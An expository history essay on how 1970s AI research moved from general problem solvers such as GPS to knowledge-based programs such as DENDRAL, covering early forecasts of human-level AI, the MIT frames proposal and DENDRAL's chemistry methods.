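# The shift in 1970s AI from general intelligence to narrow knowledge-based systems

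## General problem solving and early predictions of human-level machines

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the study of how to make computers do things that would count as intelligent if a person did them. The field took shape in the United States in the mid-1950s, and over the next fifteen years several of its founders predicted that machines would match or exceed human general intelligence within a few decades. During the 1970s, much of the field turned to programs that held specialist knowledge of a single subject. Researchers promised useful applications and largely stopped giving dates for anything broader.

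Human-level AI means a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. From the 2000s, many researchers called this artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Narrow AI means a program that does only one kind of task, however well, such as a checkers program that can beat its own author. Nearly every working program of the 1950s and 1960s was narrow, but researchers were optimistic because they believed the methods inside those programs were general.

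### Heuristic search and the combinatorial explosion

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology gave a banquet speech to the Operations Research Society of America, whose members applied mathematics to management decisions. He had prepared it with Allen Newell, a colleague who also worked at the RAND Corporation. The printed version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), divided problems into two kinds. A well-structured problem can be stated in numbers and solved by a known procedure. Drafting a sick-leave policy is an ill-structured problem, because the executive is looking for words and has no formula for finding them. Simon and Newell argued that most practical problems were ill-structured, and that computers had just begun to solve them using heuristics, or rules of thumb.

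Rules of thumb mattered because the number of possible sequences of choices grows very fast as a problem gets larger, which is known as the combinatorial explosion. If a problem takes ten steps to solve and offers ten choices at each step, there are ten billion possible sequences. A computer that checks a million sequences a second gets through them in under three hours, but it needs about three million years if the problem has twenty steps. Better hardware helps little, since a computer a thousand times faster can manage only three more steps in the same time. Real problems have even more possibilities, and Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article for the business magazine Fortune, put the number of possible choices in a game of checkers at 10^40.

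Heuristic search means looking for a solution among many possibilities, using rules of thumb to decide which to try. If a rule can eliminate eight of the ten choices at every step, a twenty-step problem shrinks to about a million sequences, which take one second to check. The search becomes less reliable, however, because the rule may eliminate the branch that holds the answer. Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), another founder of the field, started from the same idea. His *Steps toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) listed search as one of five main problem areas, along with pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction, and described unaided search as usually "enormously inefficient".

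Arthur Samuel's checkers program at IBM was the best-known success. It looked ahead through moves and replies, stored past positions and how they had turned out, and adjusted how it evaluated new ones. Burck reported that by 1964 it consistently beat Samuel.

### The General Problem Solver

Newell, Simon and the RAND programmer J. C. Shaw had already written a program, the Logic Theorist, that found proofs in symbolic logic. Its rules of thumb came largely from its designers' introspection and applied to little besides logic. The three then asked college students to solve logic problems while thinking aloud, and wrote a new program to reproduce what the students did. They called it the General Problem Solver (GPS) and presented it at a conference in Paris in June 1959. The magazine Computers and Automation (1959) printed their paper the following month.

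GPS works on any problem that a programmer can express as objects and operators. An operator turns one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves. In mathematics, the objects are expressions and the operators are rules of inference. The central method is means-ends analysis, which its developers illustrated with an everyday example. A parent wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference between the present state and the goal is distance, which a car can reduce. The car won't start because it needs a battery, and a repair shop has batteries. The parent must tell the shop that the car needs one, and can do so by telephone.

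The General Problem Solver (GPS) compares the present object with the desired one and picks out the most important difference. It then uses a table to find operators that affect that kind of difference, and tries one. If the operator can't be applied to the object, GPS sets a subgoal of changing the object so that it can, and pursues that subgoal in the same way. After applying an operator, GPS compares the result with the goal again.

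In one of the paper's logic problems, for example, GPS had to turn "R, and not-P implies Q" into "Q or P, and R".

1. R stood at the wrong end. The table linked differences of position to a rule for swapping the two sides, and GPS applied it.
2. The remaining part contained "implies" where the goal had "or". The first rule that GPS tried for this would have required a change just as hard as the one it was there to make, so GPS dropped it. The second rule rewrote "not-P implies Q" as "P or Q".
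3. A last swap gave "Q or P", and the expression matched the goal.

The whole derivation took 16 goals and subgoals. The paper then showed how GPS could use the same methods, with the rules of algebra and trigonometry in place of those of logic, to prove that (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x = 1 in 33 goals and subgoals.

GPS also had a planning method to limit the combinatorial explosion. It removed details from a problem, solved the simpler version, and used that solution as a plan for the original. This replaced one long search with several short ones. With ten choices at each step, a ten-step search has ten billion possible sequences, while two five-step searches have 200,000 in total. A plan could still fail when GPS restored the details, as the first plan did in the developers' own example.

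Newell, Shaw and Simon called the program general because its problem-solving methods were separate from its subject matter. To apply it to a new field, a programmer supplied that field's objects, operators and differences without changing the core. *G.P.S. (continued)*, a set of teaching notes from the University at Buffalo, sets it up for a monkey that must push a box under some bananas and climb on it to reach them. The operators include walking and moving the box, and the differences are the monkey's place, the box's place and what the monkey is holding. Since one method could handle logic, trigonometry and the monkey problem, it was reasonable to ask how much more it could handle. Newell, Shaw and Simon expressed some hope that GPS might manage everyday common-sense thinking. Work in business was also encouraging. Geoffrey Clarkson of MIT used the program's principles to model how an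 investment officer at a trust chose securities, and Burck wrote that in several tests the model predicted the officer's choices down to the number of shares.

Edward Feigenbaum, a protégé of Simon's, and the historian Pamela McCorduck later wrote that the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour. The researchers thought they could isolate these principles in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other work (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2016, *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*).

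GPS set the pattern for AI research for almost a decade, according to the National Academies Press' *Allen Newell*, but its successes were small. The problems came from formal domains with complete rules, and a person had already chosen the operators and ranked the differences by difficulty, which is a good part of solving a problem. Skinner's *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980* (2012) describes the Carnegie programs of the time as mostly confined to "toy" domains and generally unconcerned with knowledge of a real subject. According to UT Austin's *Problems with GPS* page, storing a complete description of the world at every step restricted the program to small problems. The page also notes that the difference between the present state and the goal can be a poor guide. For example, knowing what checkmate looks like does not tell a chess player how to open.

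GPS's designers recognized that it lacked some of the knowledge people use in particular subjects. A person doing trigonometry, for example, knows to turn everything into sines and cosines, but GPS had no such rule. The designers expected that later versions would have to learn special heuristics for each subject. In the 1970s, other researchers argued that problem solving depended mostly on this special knowledge.

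### The forecasts

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints four predictions from Simon's 1957 speech. Simon said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out; a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem; a computer would write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value; and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements. In 1964, he told Fortune that he stood by all four. The chess prediction came true in substance in 1997, forty years after the speech, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

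None of the four predictions amounts to human-level AI. The broader predictions of the period appear below, with the years they imply. The other main forecaster was I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist.

| Year | Forecaster | Prediction | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon, with Newell | Machines will handle problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied" | None: "in a visible future" |
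| 1959 | Good | "A really useful artificial brain" in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ | 1972 to 1989 |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 |
| 1961 | Minsky | "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence" | None |
| 1962 | Good | A machine at the level of "the baby Newton and better", then explosive progress in science | 1978 |
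| 1964 | Minsky | Computers in many ways smarter than people in thirty years | 1994 |
| 1965 | Good | An "ultraintelligent machine", "more probable than not" | By the end of the twentieth century |
| 1967 | Minsky | "Few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" | "Within a generation" |
| 1970 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994, give or take ten years |

The 1964 entry comes from Burck. The others come from Muehlhauser, who read the predictions in their original publications, where the context changes the meaning of several.

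Good's predictions were the boldest and also the most carefully hedged. The 1959 estimate applied only if someone built such a machine within a hundred years, which Good thought more likely than not. Good had in mind an ultraintelligent machine, which would far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. It could also design a better machine, setting off an "explosion" of further improvement. In 1962 Good argued from biology that the hard part was to match the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because evolution took billions of years to produce the human baby and only about a million of those were in human form. Good thought that going from the lizard to a baby, and then to a baby Newton, was mainly a matter of expense, and put the project's cost at between $50 million and $5 billion. The central date slipped by fifteen years over eleven years of forecasts, from about 1979 in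 the first to 1994 in the last.

Simon's "within twenty years" is probably the most quoted line of the period. It comes from a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985, though writers often date it to 1965, when Simon reprinted the essay in a book. A few lines later, Simon used comparative advantage, the economic principle that work goes to whoever is relatively better at it, to predict which jobs people would still hold. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) gives the textbook case of a person who is better than a colleague at both management and secretarial work but may still do best to leave the secretarial work to the colleague. Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in work on rough terrain, such as driving earth-moving equipment, in some face-to-face service jobs, and in some kinds of problem solving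 that nobody had reduced to a routine.

Muehlhauser concludes that it is unclear whether Simon meant human-level AI at all, which may go a little too far. Simon's technical claim, read literally, describes human-level AI. His passage on jobs does not contradict that claim, because comparative advantage holds even between a person and a machine that is better at everything. The passage does show that Simon pictured people working alongside machines in 1980, which is very different from Good's intelligence explosion.

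Minsky's predictions were less definite than their reputation suggests. In 1961 Minsky, then 33, said only that machines "may" surpass people in "our lifetime", which left several decades. The thirty-year forecast of 1964 depended on very clever people first working very long hours. Asked when a computer could hold a reasonable conversation, Minsky said ten years, or five with hard work, and added, "if we loaf, we may never have it." The 1967 statement was firmer. Minsky was "convinced" of it and expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be "substantially solved" in the same span.

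The most dramatic forecast is one that Minsky denied making. In November 1970 Life magazine ran "Meet Shaky, the first electronic person" (Darrach, 1970), an article about Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The article quoted Minsky as saying "with quiet certitude" that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being in "from three to eight years" and would reach genius level within months after that. Other researchers supposedly found the timetable wishful and asked for fifteen years.

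Minsky rejected the quotation as soon as it appeared and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997 he called it "made up" and recalled holding a far vaguer view, though Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that view before 1981. There are also independent reasons to distrust the article. Bertram Raphael, who worked on Shakey and had spent much time with Darrach, said that the robot was out of action during the visits while the team changed computers, and that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that Shakey could roam the Moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. The article should not count as evidence for Minsky's "three to eight years" or for the fifteen years that Darrach attributed to unnamed colleagues.

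Without the Life article, only a few forecasts from a few people remain, and they were not typical of what the field published. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI papers did not indicate how soon their authors expected human-level AI. In a later collection of 65 individual forecasts, only five came from the earliest AI scientists before 1971. Some of the researchers who published no forecast may have shared Simon's confidence. John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963, reportedly to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade, although the report dates from 1988. But people who expect quick success have more reason to publish a date than people who do not, so the surviving forecasts probably make the field look more optimistic than it was.

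Some well-placed people openly doubted such predictions. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched AI, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky argued that computers would soon do far more than they did then. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, replied that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

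## The argument that knowledge matters more than general reasoning

While Shannon and Pierce doubted that intelligent machines would arrive soon, some AI researchers in the late 1960s began to doubt the reliance on general reasoning. They concluded that programs like GPS stayed confined to small formal problems because general reasoning could not make up for knowing little about the subject. Groups at Stanford and MIT each developed this idea in much the same language but with different goals.

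### The case against general problem solvers

The Stanford group came to the idea through DENDRAL, a program that works out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory measurements. *On Generality and Problem Solving* (1971), by DENDRAL's designers Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg, distinguished a problem solver's generality from its expertness. Generality is the range of problems it can attempt, while expertness is how good its answers are and whether it reaches them with reasonable effort. The designers thought that more of one usually meant less of the other. Newell had argued in 1969 that this happens because each extra condition in the statement of a problem gives a method something to exploit, so a method that assumes less has less to work with.

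The 1971 paper sets out the case against general problem solvers roughly as follows:

1. General problem solvers are too weak to serve as the basis of high-performance programs.
2. The best general problem solvers anyone knows are people, and people are weak and shallow outside their own specialties.
3. Skill in one specialty transfers only slightly to another. A chess master, for example, is unlikely to be an expert in algebra or in chemical analysis.
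4. An expert is therefore a specialist, who relies on knowledge, methods and rules of thumb that belong to one subject.

Some researchers proposed the "big switch hypothesis" to explain how a problem solver could still be general. They described a general problem solver as a collection of specialists connected to a switch that selects the right one for each new problem.

Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg presented this case as one extreme, with GPS at the other. They preferred a combination, in which DENDRAL kept its general methods and used specialists to guide them. Six years later, in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) quoted the same passage as his group's position. He left out its opening words, "In this view", which makes a position under discussion look like a conclusion. He added that later evidence from every laboratory had only confirmed it.

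In a 1977 paper, Feigenbaum argued even more firmly that a program's problem-solving power came mainly from its specialist knowledge, and "only very secondarily" from the generality and power of its method of drawing conclusions. Programs therefore had to be rich in knowledge, he concluded, even if they were poor in methods. He summarized this as "in the knowledge is the power", and researchers later called the idea the knowledge principle.

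Feigenbaum also thought that most expert knowledge consists of good guesses and good practice built up through experience. In his view, experts cannot easily state this knowledge because they know more than they realize, but a second person can draw it out by working through many specific cases with them. If he was right, loading a chemistry textbook into a general reasoning program would not produce an expert chemist.

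### The checkerboard with two corners removed

In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, used a puzzle of McCarthy's to explain how knowledge helps. Two squares are removed from opposite corners of a checkerboard, leaving 62. The solver must decide whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two adjacent squares, can cover the remaining squares exactly.

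A program that relies on search lays dominoes until it gets stuck, then backs up and tries something else. If it always covers the first empty square, it can lay each domino only across or down. With 31 dominoes, that allows at most about two billion sequences. A computer that checks a million sequences a second would need about 36 minutes to check that many. Michie thought that no search could solve the puzzle, which is too strong a claim for a board of this size. But he told doubtful readers to imagine a board of 80 by 80. That board takes 3,199 dominoes, which raises the upper limit to about 10^963 sequences.

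The colours of a chessboard's squares make it unnecessary to search through arrangements of dominoes. Two opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each and therefore cannot cover the remaining board. The proof is the same length for an 80 by 80 board.

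Michie said that stored knowledge has two uses: it gives a program enough facts for the solution to follow in principle, and it lets the program avoid or shorten the search. The rules of the domino puzzle are already enough to settle the answer, so the fact about colours is useful only because it makes the answer quicker to find. Michie's other examples included programs that interpret line drawings of solid objects by labelling each line as, say, a convex edge, a concave edge or the edge of a shadow. One kind of junction has about 125,000 possible combinations of labels, but only about 70 can occur in a real scene. A program with a theory of how edges meet can ignore the rest.

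The checkerboard example also shows a gap in the argument, because a person supplied the decisive fact. The puzzle would be the same on a plain white grid, but the solver would have to think of colouring the squares. Michie acknowledged that nobody had yet devised a program that could invent such useful representations. Even with the colours, the solver still has to count the squares and draw the conclusion, which takes a little general reasoning.

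### Power and knowledge strategies

At MIT, Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert presented the issue as a choice between two directions for research. They first did so in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (Minsky and Papert, 1970), a funding request to the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency. A revised version appeared a year later in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky and Papert, 1971), which became a book in 1974.

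The power strategy is to increase computational power in general. This may involve new kinds of computers, better search or better logical deduction, all improvements that are meant to apply to any subject. The knowledge strategy is to find better ways to express, recognize and use particular kinds of knowledge.

The argument was aimed mainly at mechanical theorem proving, in which a program deduces conclusions from a list of statements, such as axioms of algebra or everyday facts like "pencils are at desks" and "desks are in houses". These programs did well on simple problems with short, carefully chosen lists. On longer lists, the combinatorial explosion stopped them even when the question was easy. They also failed on advanced theorems when they had too little knowledge.

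The knowledge strategy meant more than adding facts, because each new fact gives a program more to search through unless the program can also identify when the fact is relevant. Minsky and Papert gave the example of a mathematician finding the volume of an unusual shape, who might cut it into familiar shapes, or enclose it in one and subtract the extra volume. The knowledge of when to try these methods does not appear in the finished proof, but the mathematician needed it to find the proof. Theorem provers made little provision for this kind of knowledge.

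Minsky and Papert were blunter about the competition in their 1970 proposal, telling the agency that dozens or perhaps hundreds of people were working on deduction while almost everyone avoided the problem of knowledge. They added that they were not encouraging their students to work on improving the standard deductive methods. They were asking for funds to do something else, so their account of rival work was not neutral. But they acknowledged that nobody held either position in its extreme form, and called the distinction a "caricature" of a trade-off they did not yet know how to discuss.

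In 1977 Ira Goldstein and his MIT colleague Papert announced "a shift in paradigm" in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*. They wrote that the fundamental problem was now to represent large amounts of knowledge so that a program could use them effectively, rather than to find a few powerful techniques. They based this on a decade of experience in which uniform search and logic had proved hopelessly inefficient on complex problems that involved a lot of knowledge. Feigenbaum quoted them the same year to show how far opinion had moved. He recalled that in 1967 people usually said that DENDRAL sounded like good chemistry and asked what it had to do with AI.

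Goldstein and Papert were reporting that their own side had won, since Papert had helped draw the contrast between knowledge and general reasoning. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, gives their account some outside support. According to Haigh, insider histories agree that the field moved in the late 1960s and 1970s from powerful reasoning mechanisms to better ways of representing knowledge. He quotes a 1983 textbook by Elaine Rich, which called the need for knowledge one of the few firm results of AI's first twenty years. Haigh also says that search remained the central mechanism in AI, so researchers had mostly changed what guided it.

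### An engineering rule and a theory of intelligence

The phrase "knowledge is power" combined two claims. At Stanford it was mainly an engineering rule that a narrow program needs an expert's knowledge to match the expert at a task. Researchers could test the rule by comparing a program's answers with an expert's. Feigenbaum said DENDRAL had shown that specialist knowledge was important for expert performance, and acknowledged that such programs were useful only "in narrow specialties".

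At MIT the claim was part of a theory of general intelligence. Minsky and Papert pointed out that even a young child is far more versatile than their programs, each of which could do only one kind of thing. They wanted programs that would not need rebuilding whenever a problem changed slightly. In the 1970 proposal they had said that the most direct path to such generality was to use many kinds of knowledge in the same system. DENDRAL was not their model. They regarded hard technical problems as "almost routine" for programs, provided that the knowledge fitted a restricted form, but the programs lacked common sense.

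One of Minsky and Papert's examples was the fable of the fox and the crow. The fox praises the crow's voice and asks it to sing, and the crow drops the meat it is holding. A child can tell whether the fox really thought the crow had a lovely voice, but a program cannot work this out just by parsing the sentences, however simple they are. It needs some account of flattery, including the idea that a speaker may have purposes other than telling the truth. It also needs a few facts, such as that crows sing badly and that foxes in stories are cunning. Minsky and Papert were convinced that a powerful intelligence could operate in the real world with the equivalent of less than a million statements, but they did not show how they arrived at that number.

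MIT's main proposal for organizing this knowledge was the frame, a structured description of a typical situation. Minsky (1974), in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, argued that most existing theories built thought out of pieces too small and unstructured to explain common sense. The upper part of a frame holds what is always true of the situation. The lower part has slots for the details of a particular case, and a slot can limit what may fill it. Slots usually come with default values, which the program assumes until it learns otherwise. Minsky also attached information to each frame about how to use it, what to expect next, and what to do if that expectation is wrong.

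Goldstein and Papert illustrated the idea with a restaurant frame by the AI researcher Roger Schank, who called it a script. It has four scenes: entering, ordering, eating and leaving. If a program reads only that John left a tip, it can use the frame to work out that the tip was for the waitress.

A harder example came from Eugene Charniak, a graduate student at MIT. Janet decides to buy a toy top for Jack's birthday. Penny tells her not to, because Jack has a top and "will make you take it back". A reader knows that "it" means the new top. A rule that chose the most recently mentioned object would pick the top Jack already owns. General rules about when shops exchange goods could lead to the right answer, but the program would first have to find them among many similar rules. A birthday frame can store the specific problem that the child may already have the present and want it returned.

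Frames therefore replace some deduction with memory. This works if most situations resemble earlier ones, as Goldstein and Papert believed they do. They listed questions the theory had not yet answered, including how a system would acquire its frames and understand a new situation. Few programs used frames at the time. Minsky later recalled, in *The Frame Idea*, that most readers had found the 1974 essay too vague. He thought the vagueness had helped, since a more detailed theory might have led other scientists to test it instead of adding their own ideas. The vagueness also made frames much harder to judge than a program whose answers could be compared with an expert's.

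Minsky and Papert also planned to build "micro-worlds", simplified models of small parts of reality, and eventually to join them together. The best known was a table of coloured blocks in SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd wrote for his MIT thesis in 1971. SHRDLU answered typed questions about the blocks and moved them on command. Researchers hoped its techniques would lead to more general understanding of language, but Haigh reports that this did not happen. Winograd later said the famous demonstration dialogue was carefully scripted and the program had never worked reliably, even with blocks.

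The two groups' aims overlapped somewhat. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) wrote in *DENDRAL* that the project had also sought generality, by automating how a program acquires specialist knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum later extended the Stanford rule to general intelligence, but the evidence for the rule did not support this extension. A program that matches chemists on a few families of molecules shows that knowledge can produce expert performance on a narrow task, but not that enough such knowledge would give a program a child's versatility.

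### From human experts to machines

Feigenbaum and colleagues based the Stanford argument on facts about people that support it less well than they seem to. They offered no measurements of how much skill transfers between subjects, and their examples were chess, algebra and chemical analysis, which few people ever master. Michie pointed out that a lifetime of practice makes everyone a grandmaster at finding their way around and handling objects, so people do not notice these skills. The same is true of following a conversation or a children's story. Practice presumably builds knowledge, so this fits the view that knowledge matters, but it also means that people are less "weak and shallow" outside their professions than Feigenbaum and colleagues assumed.

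Low transfer is also compatible with a strong general ability to learn. A chess master who knows no algebra can study it, which no program of 1971 could do. Comparing a trained expert with a finished program leaves out this ability to learn. Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg ended by suggesting that the ability to learn specialties as needed might be the most important thing about human problem solving, and that designers should perhaps look for generality there. Minsky and Papert likewise thought that an intelligent person has somehow acquired procedures for organizing further knowledge.

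Machines also have different limits from people. A person has time to master only a few subjects, while a computer could in principle hold thousands of specialist programs, as the big switch hypothesis requires, and this helps the case for knowledge. But a general method that is hopeless for a person who can consider a few dozen possibilities may work well on a machine that can check millions. A designer therefore cannot tell from the limits of human experts which approach will work better. Goldstein and Papert were confident that the main obstacle was how to represent knowledge, and that hardware was not a fundamental limit. The computer scientist Richard Sutton later argued the opposite, that general methods which exploit growing computing power work best in the long run.

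### Whether general methods were useless or insufficient

DENDRAL's record is often the main evidence against general methods, but it shows the advantage of specific knowledge over broader knowledge of the same subject, rather than of knowledge over pure reasoning. Feigenbaum and colleagues estimated that DENDRAL's specialized methods were up to thirty thousand times faster than its general ones on some problems, but those general methods already contained a good deal of chemistry. The comparison covered only organic molecules without rings and did not measure how the General Problem Solver (GPS) would have done.

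The designers also wrote that DENDRAL's specialists "did not replace the generalists". When the program had no specialist for a molecule, it fell back on its general methods, which the designers thought was perhaps its most important option. The group had also written a program that derived specialist rules for particular families of molecules from the general theory of how molecules break apart.

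The MIT researchers also saw a need for general methods. Goldstein and Papert wanted practical knowledge of each subject to supplement general techniques. Minsky and Papert accepted that scientists use general problem-solving methods on new problems, though they doubted that these methods explain why some people are much smarter than others. Their 1970 proposal had made a stronger case for knowledge, saying that even a trivial deductive system might be good enough if it had enough knowledge, while the most powerful one would be useless without it. Even on that view, a program needs some general way of drawing conclusions.

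The argument shows that general methods were insufficient for expert performance, at least on the computers of the time, but not that they were useless. Feigenbaum's claim that reasoning methods matter "only very secondarily" goes further than the evidence, which came largely from narrow programs. In each case, someone had chosen a task for which an expert could supply the knowledge in advance, and a simple method of reasoning was then enough. On a problem nobody had prepared it for, such a program could have relied only on its general methods.

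## DENDRAL and the use of chemical knowledge to limit search

The Stanford group's main evidence for its argument came from DENDRAL, a project that began in 1965. Feigenbaum wanted to study how scientists form hypotheses from data, as an alternative to the puzzles and games that Newell and Simon had used. Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist at Stanford, suggested working out the structure of molecules. He was involved in NASA's search for life on Mars and wanted a way to identify compounds there that were not listed in any library on Earth. DENDRAL never flew in space because, according to Lindsay and colleagues, NASA fixed the design of its 1975 Viking mission by 1970, before any computer fit for space was powerful enough to run the program.

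### Working backwards from fragments

A chemist often knows which atoms a molecule contains but not how they are joined. Chemists call different arrangements of the same atoms isomers, and their number grows very fast with the size of the molecule. For example, among amines (compounds built around a nitrogen atom) with no rings or double bonds, there are 8 possible structures with four carbon atoms, 1,238 with ten and 14,715,813 with twenty.

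A mass spectrometer provides indirect evidence about how a molecule's atoms are arranged. It fires electrons at a sample, which breaks the molecules into pieces, and then sorts the electrically charged pieces by mass. The resulting mass spectrum lists the masses and the relative amount of each. Copies of the same molecule break in different places and some pieces break again, so the fragments overlap. Chemists could predict roughly which fragments a known structure would produce, but they could not reverse the calculation to get the structure from the fragments.

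Lederberg had devised a procedure called the "dendritic algorithm", or DENDRAL for short, that listed every possible arrangement of a set of atoms exactly once, as long as the molecule had no rings. The procedure turned the chemist's task into the kind of search that AI researchers knew from chess.

### Plan, generate and test

The mature program worked in three stages.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
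|---|---|---|
| Plan | The mass spectrum, any other instrument data, and rules for interpreting them | Groups of atoms that the molecule must or must not contain |
| Generate | The molecule's atoms, with limits from the plan or from a chemist | Every structure that fits the limits |
| Test | The candidate structures, and rules for how molecules break | Candidates ranked by how well their predicted spectra match the real one |

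The first version had no planning stage. Feigenbaum and colleagues reported its results for leucine, an amino acid whose atoms can be arranged in about 10,000 ways. General rules about which molecules are stable cut the number to 3,275. Feigenbaum gave an example in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007): two oxygen atoms joined together make an unstable compound, so the program could drop every structure with that pair. A rough check against the spectrum during generation left 288 candidates, and the test stage excluded 277 of them. The right structure tied for second place among the remaining 11.

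The rough check assumed that any bond could break, which was nearly true of amino acids but not of other families of compounds. The group then tried running its full prediction program on each half-built structure. This was slow, and it worked badly because the theory was best at predicting breaks near the ends of a molecule, while the generator built outward from the middle. The planning stage avoided both problems by interpreting the spectrum before the search began.

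The planning rule for ketones is an example. A ketone has a carbon atom double-bonded to an oxygen atom, with a carbon chain on each side. The carbon and oxygen together weigh 28 mass units. The molecule tends to break on one side or the other of this pair, leaving the pair attached to one of the chains. The two fragments that can form this way both include the pair, so their masses add up to the mass of the whole molecule plus 28. DENDRAL therefore searched the spectrum for two peaks whose masses had this sum. It also required strong peaks 28 units below each, which the bare chains would produce.

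The ketone 3-octanone, for example, has a mass of 128 and chains that weigh 29 and 71. The expected fragments weigh 57 and 99, which add up to 156, or 128 plus 28. Once DENDRAL had identified a ketone, it treated the carbon and oxygen as a single unit and generated only structures with chains of the right weights. The formula of 3-octanone allows 698 structures. Planning reduced these to four, and the test stage ranked the correct structure first.

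The rules in the test stage ran the other way, from a pattern of atoms to a predicted break. One rule for estrogens, a family of hormones that share a skeleton of four rings, amounts to this:

- **Pattern:** the molecule contains the estrogen skeleton.
- **Predicted break:** the bond between atoms 14 and 15 and the bond between atoms 13 and 17 both break, and the piece that includes atom 14 carries the charge.

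This break removes three carbon atoms from one of the rings, along with anything attached to them. An extra group of atoms in an unknown estrogen will therefore make the charged piece heavier only if the group is elsewhere on the skeleton. Later versions of DENDRAL also used rules of this kind in planning, trying the extra atoms at different places and checking which placements fitted the spectrum.

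Writing the chemistry as separate rules also made the program easier to change. By about 1967, DENDRAL had accumulated so much new knowledge that the group feared the program would become impossible to modify. Ten years later, Feigenbaum reported that chemists were making most of the additions themselves.

### One amine among 14.7 million

In his 1977 report, Feigenbaum used an amine with 20 carbon atoms to show how much a second source of knowledge could help. He gave its formula as C20H45N, which must be a misprint, because 20 carbon atoms and one nitrogen can hold at most 43 hydrogens. His figures match those his group published in 1971 for N,N-dimethyl-n-octadecylamine, or C20H43N, in which the nitrogen atom is bonded to two methyl groups (CH3) and a straight chain of 18 carbons.

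1. The formula allows 14,715,813 structures.
2. DENDRAL's knowledge of mass spectrometry reduced these to 1,284,792. The spectrum gave good evidence about the atoms next to the nitrogen and the weight of the rest of the molecule, but little about how the rest branched. A group of 17 carbons can branch in 321,198 ways, and four times that number is exactly 1,284,792. The program had apparently narrowed the nitrogen's surroundings to four possibilities and learned nothing about the shape of the long chain.
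3. The group then added data from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which uses magnetic fields to detect particular small structures in a molecule. NMR could show how many methyl groups there were and how many were attached to the nitrogen. Carbon chains in a molecule like this end in methyl groups, so every extra branch adds one. With two methyl groups on the nitrogen and only one elsewhere, the other carbons had to form a straight chain. One structure remained, and it was the right one.

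The plan alone determined the answer, so there was nothing left to search. DENDRAL solved the average amine problem in about half a second, compared with a few minutes for ketones. In the full set of 62 amines, it was left with a single candidate 47 times and never with more than 24. Feigenbaum recalled in 2007 that the program had "probably never" given chemists only one answer. The amine results contradict him, though he may have been right about the harder problems chemists brought to the program.

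The example shows how a few simple facts can replace an enormous search. But the program was given a new measurement as well as the knowledge to interpret it. Feigenbaum and colleagues acknowledged that human experts with only the mass spectrum would have done no better, and perhaps worse. The example therefore does not show how much of the improvement came from knowing more chemistry and how much came from having more data.

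### A general generator and a few expert families

Lederberg's original procedure could not handle rings, which most interesting molecules have. With the help of a mathematician, the group developed a new generator called CONGEN, for "constrained generation", and proved that its method would list every structure exactly once. A chemist could use CONGEN without instrument data by typing in conclusions reached in other ways. In one demonstration, the user entered the formula C12H14O and specified a ketone in a ring of five atoms, no methyl groups and several other conditions. CONGEN returned 47 structures.

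Feigenbaum wrote that no person could match CONGEN at this task. DENDRAL's ability to interpret instrument data was much narrower, and it rivalled experts only on the few families of molecules for which the group had supplied specialist rules. The 1971 paper rated it a novice "or worse" on the rest, which the paper described as most of chemistry. CONGEN could be general because it left the chemist to interpret the data.

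Feigenbaum claimed that DENDRAL was usually much faster than human experts, and more accurate, on the few families of molecules it covered. He said the group had published 25 papers in major chemistry journals. Chemists at Stanford used the system every day, and chemists elsewhere, including some in industry, reached it over a commercial computer network. The British government was paying for work at Edinburgh to bring it to industrial users.

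All of these claims came from the people who built the program. Chemistry journals found the results worth publishing, but publication does not show that the program outperformed experts. Michie, who was not part of the project, wrote in 1973 that DENDRAL outperformed postdoctoral chemists on certain classes of compounds, but he cited the group's own paper and reprinted its figures.

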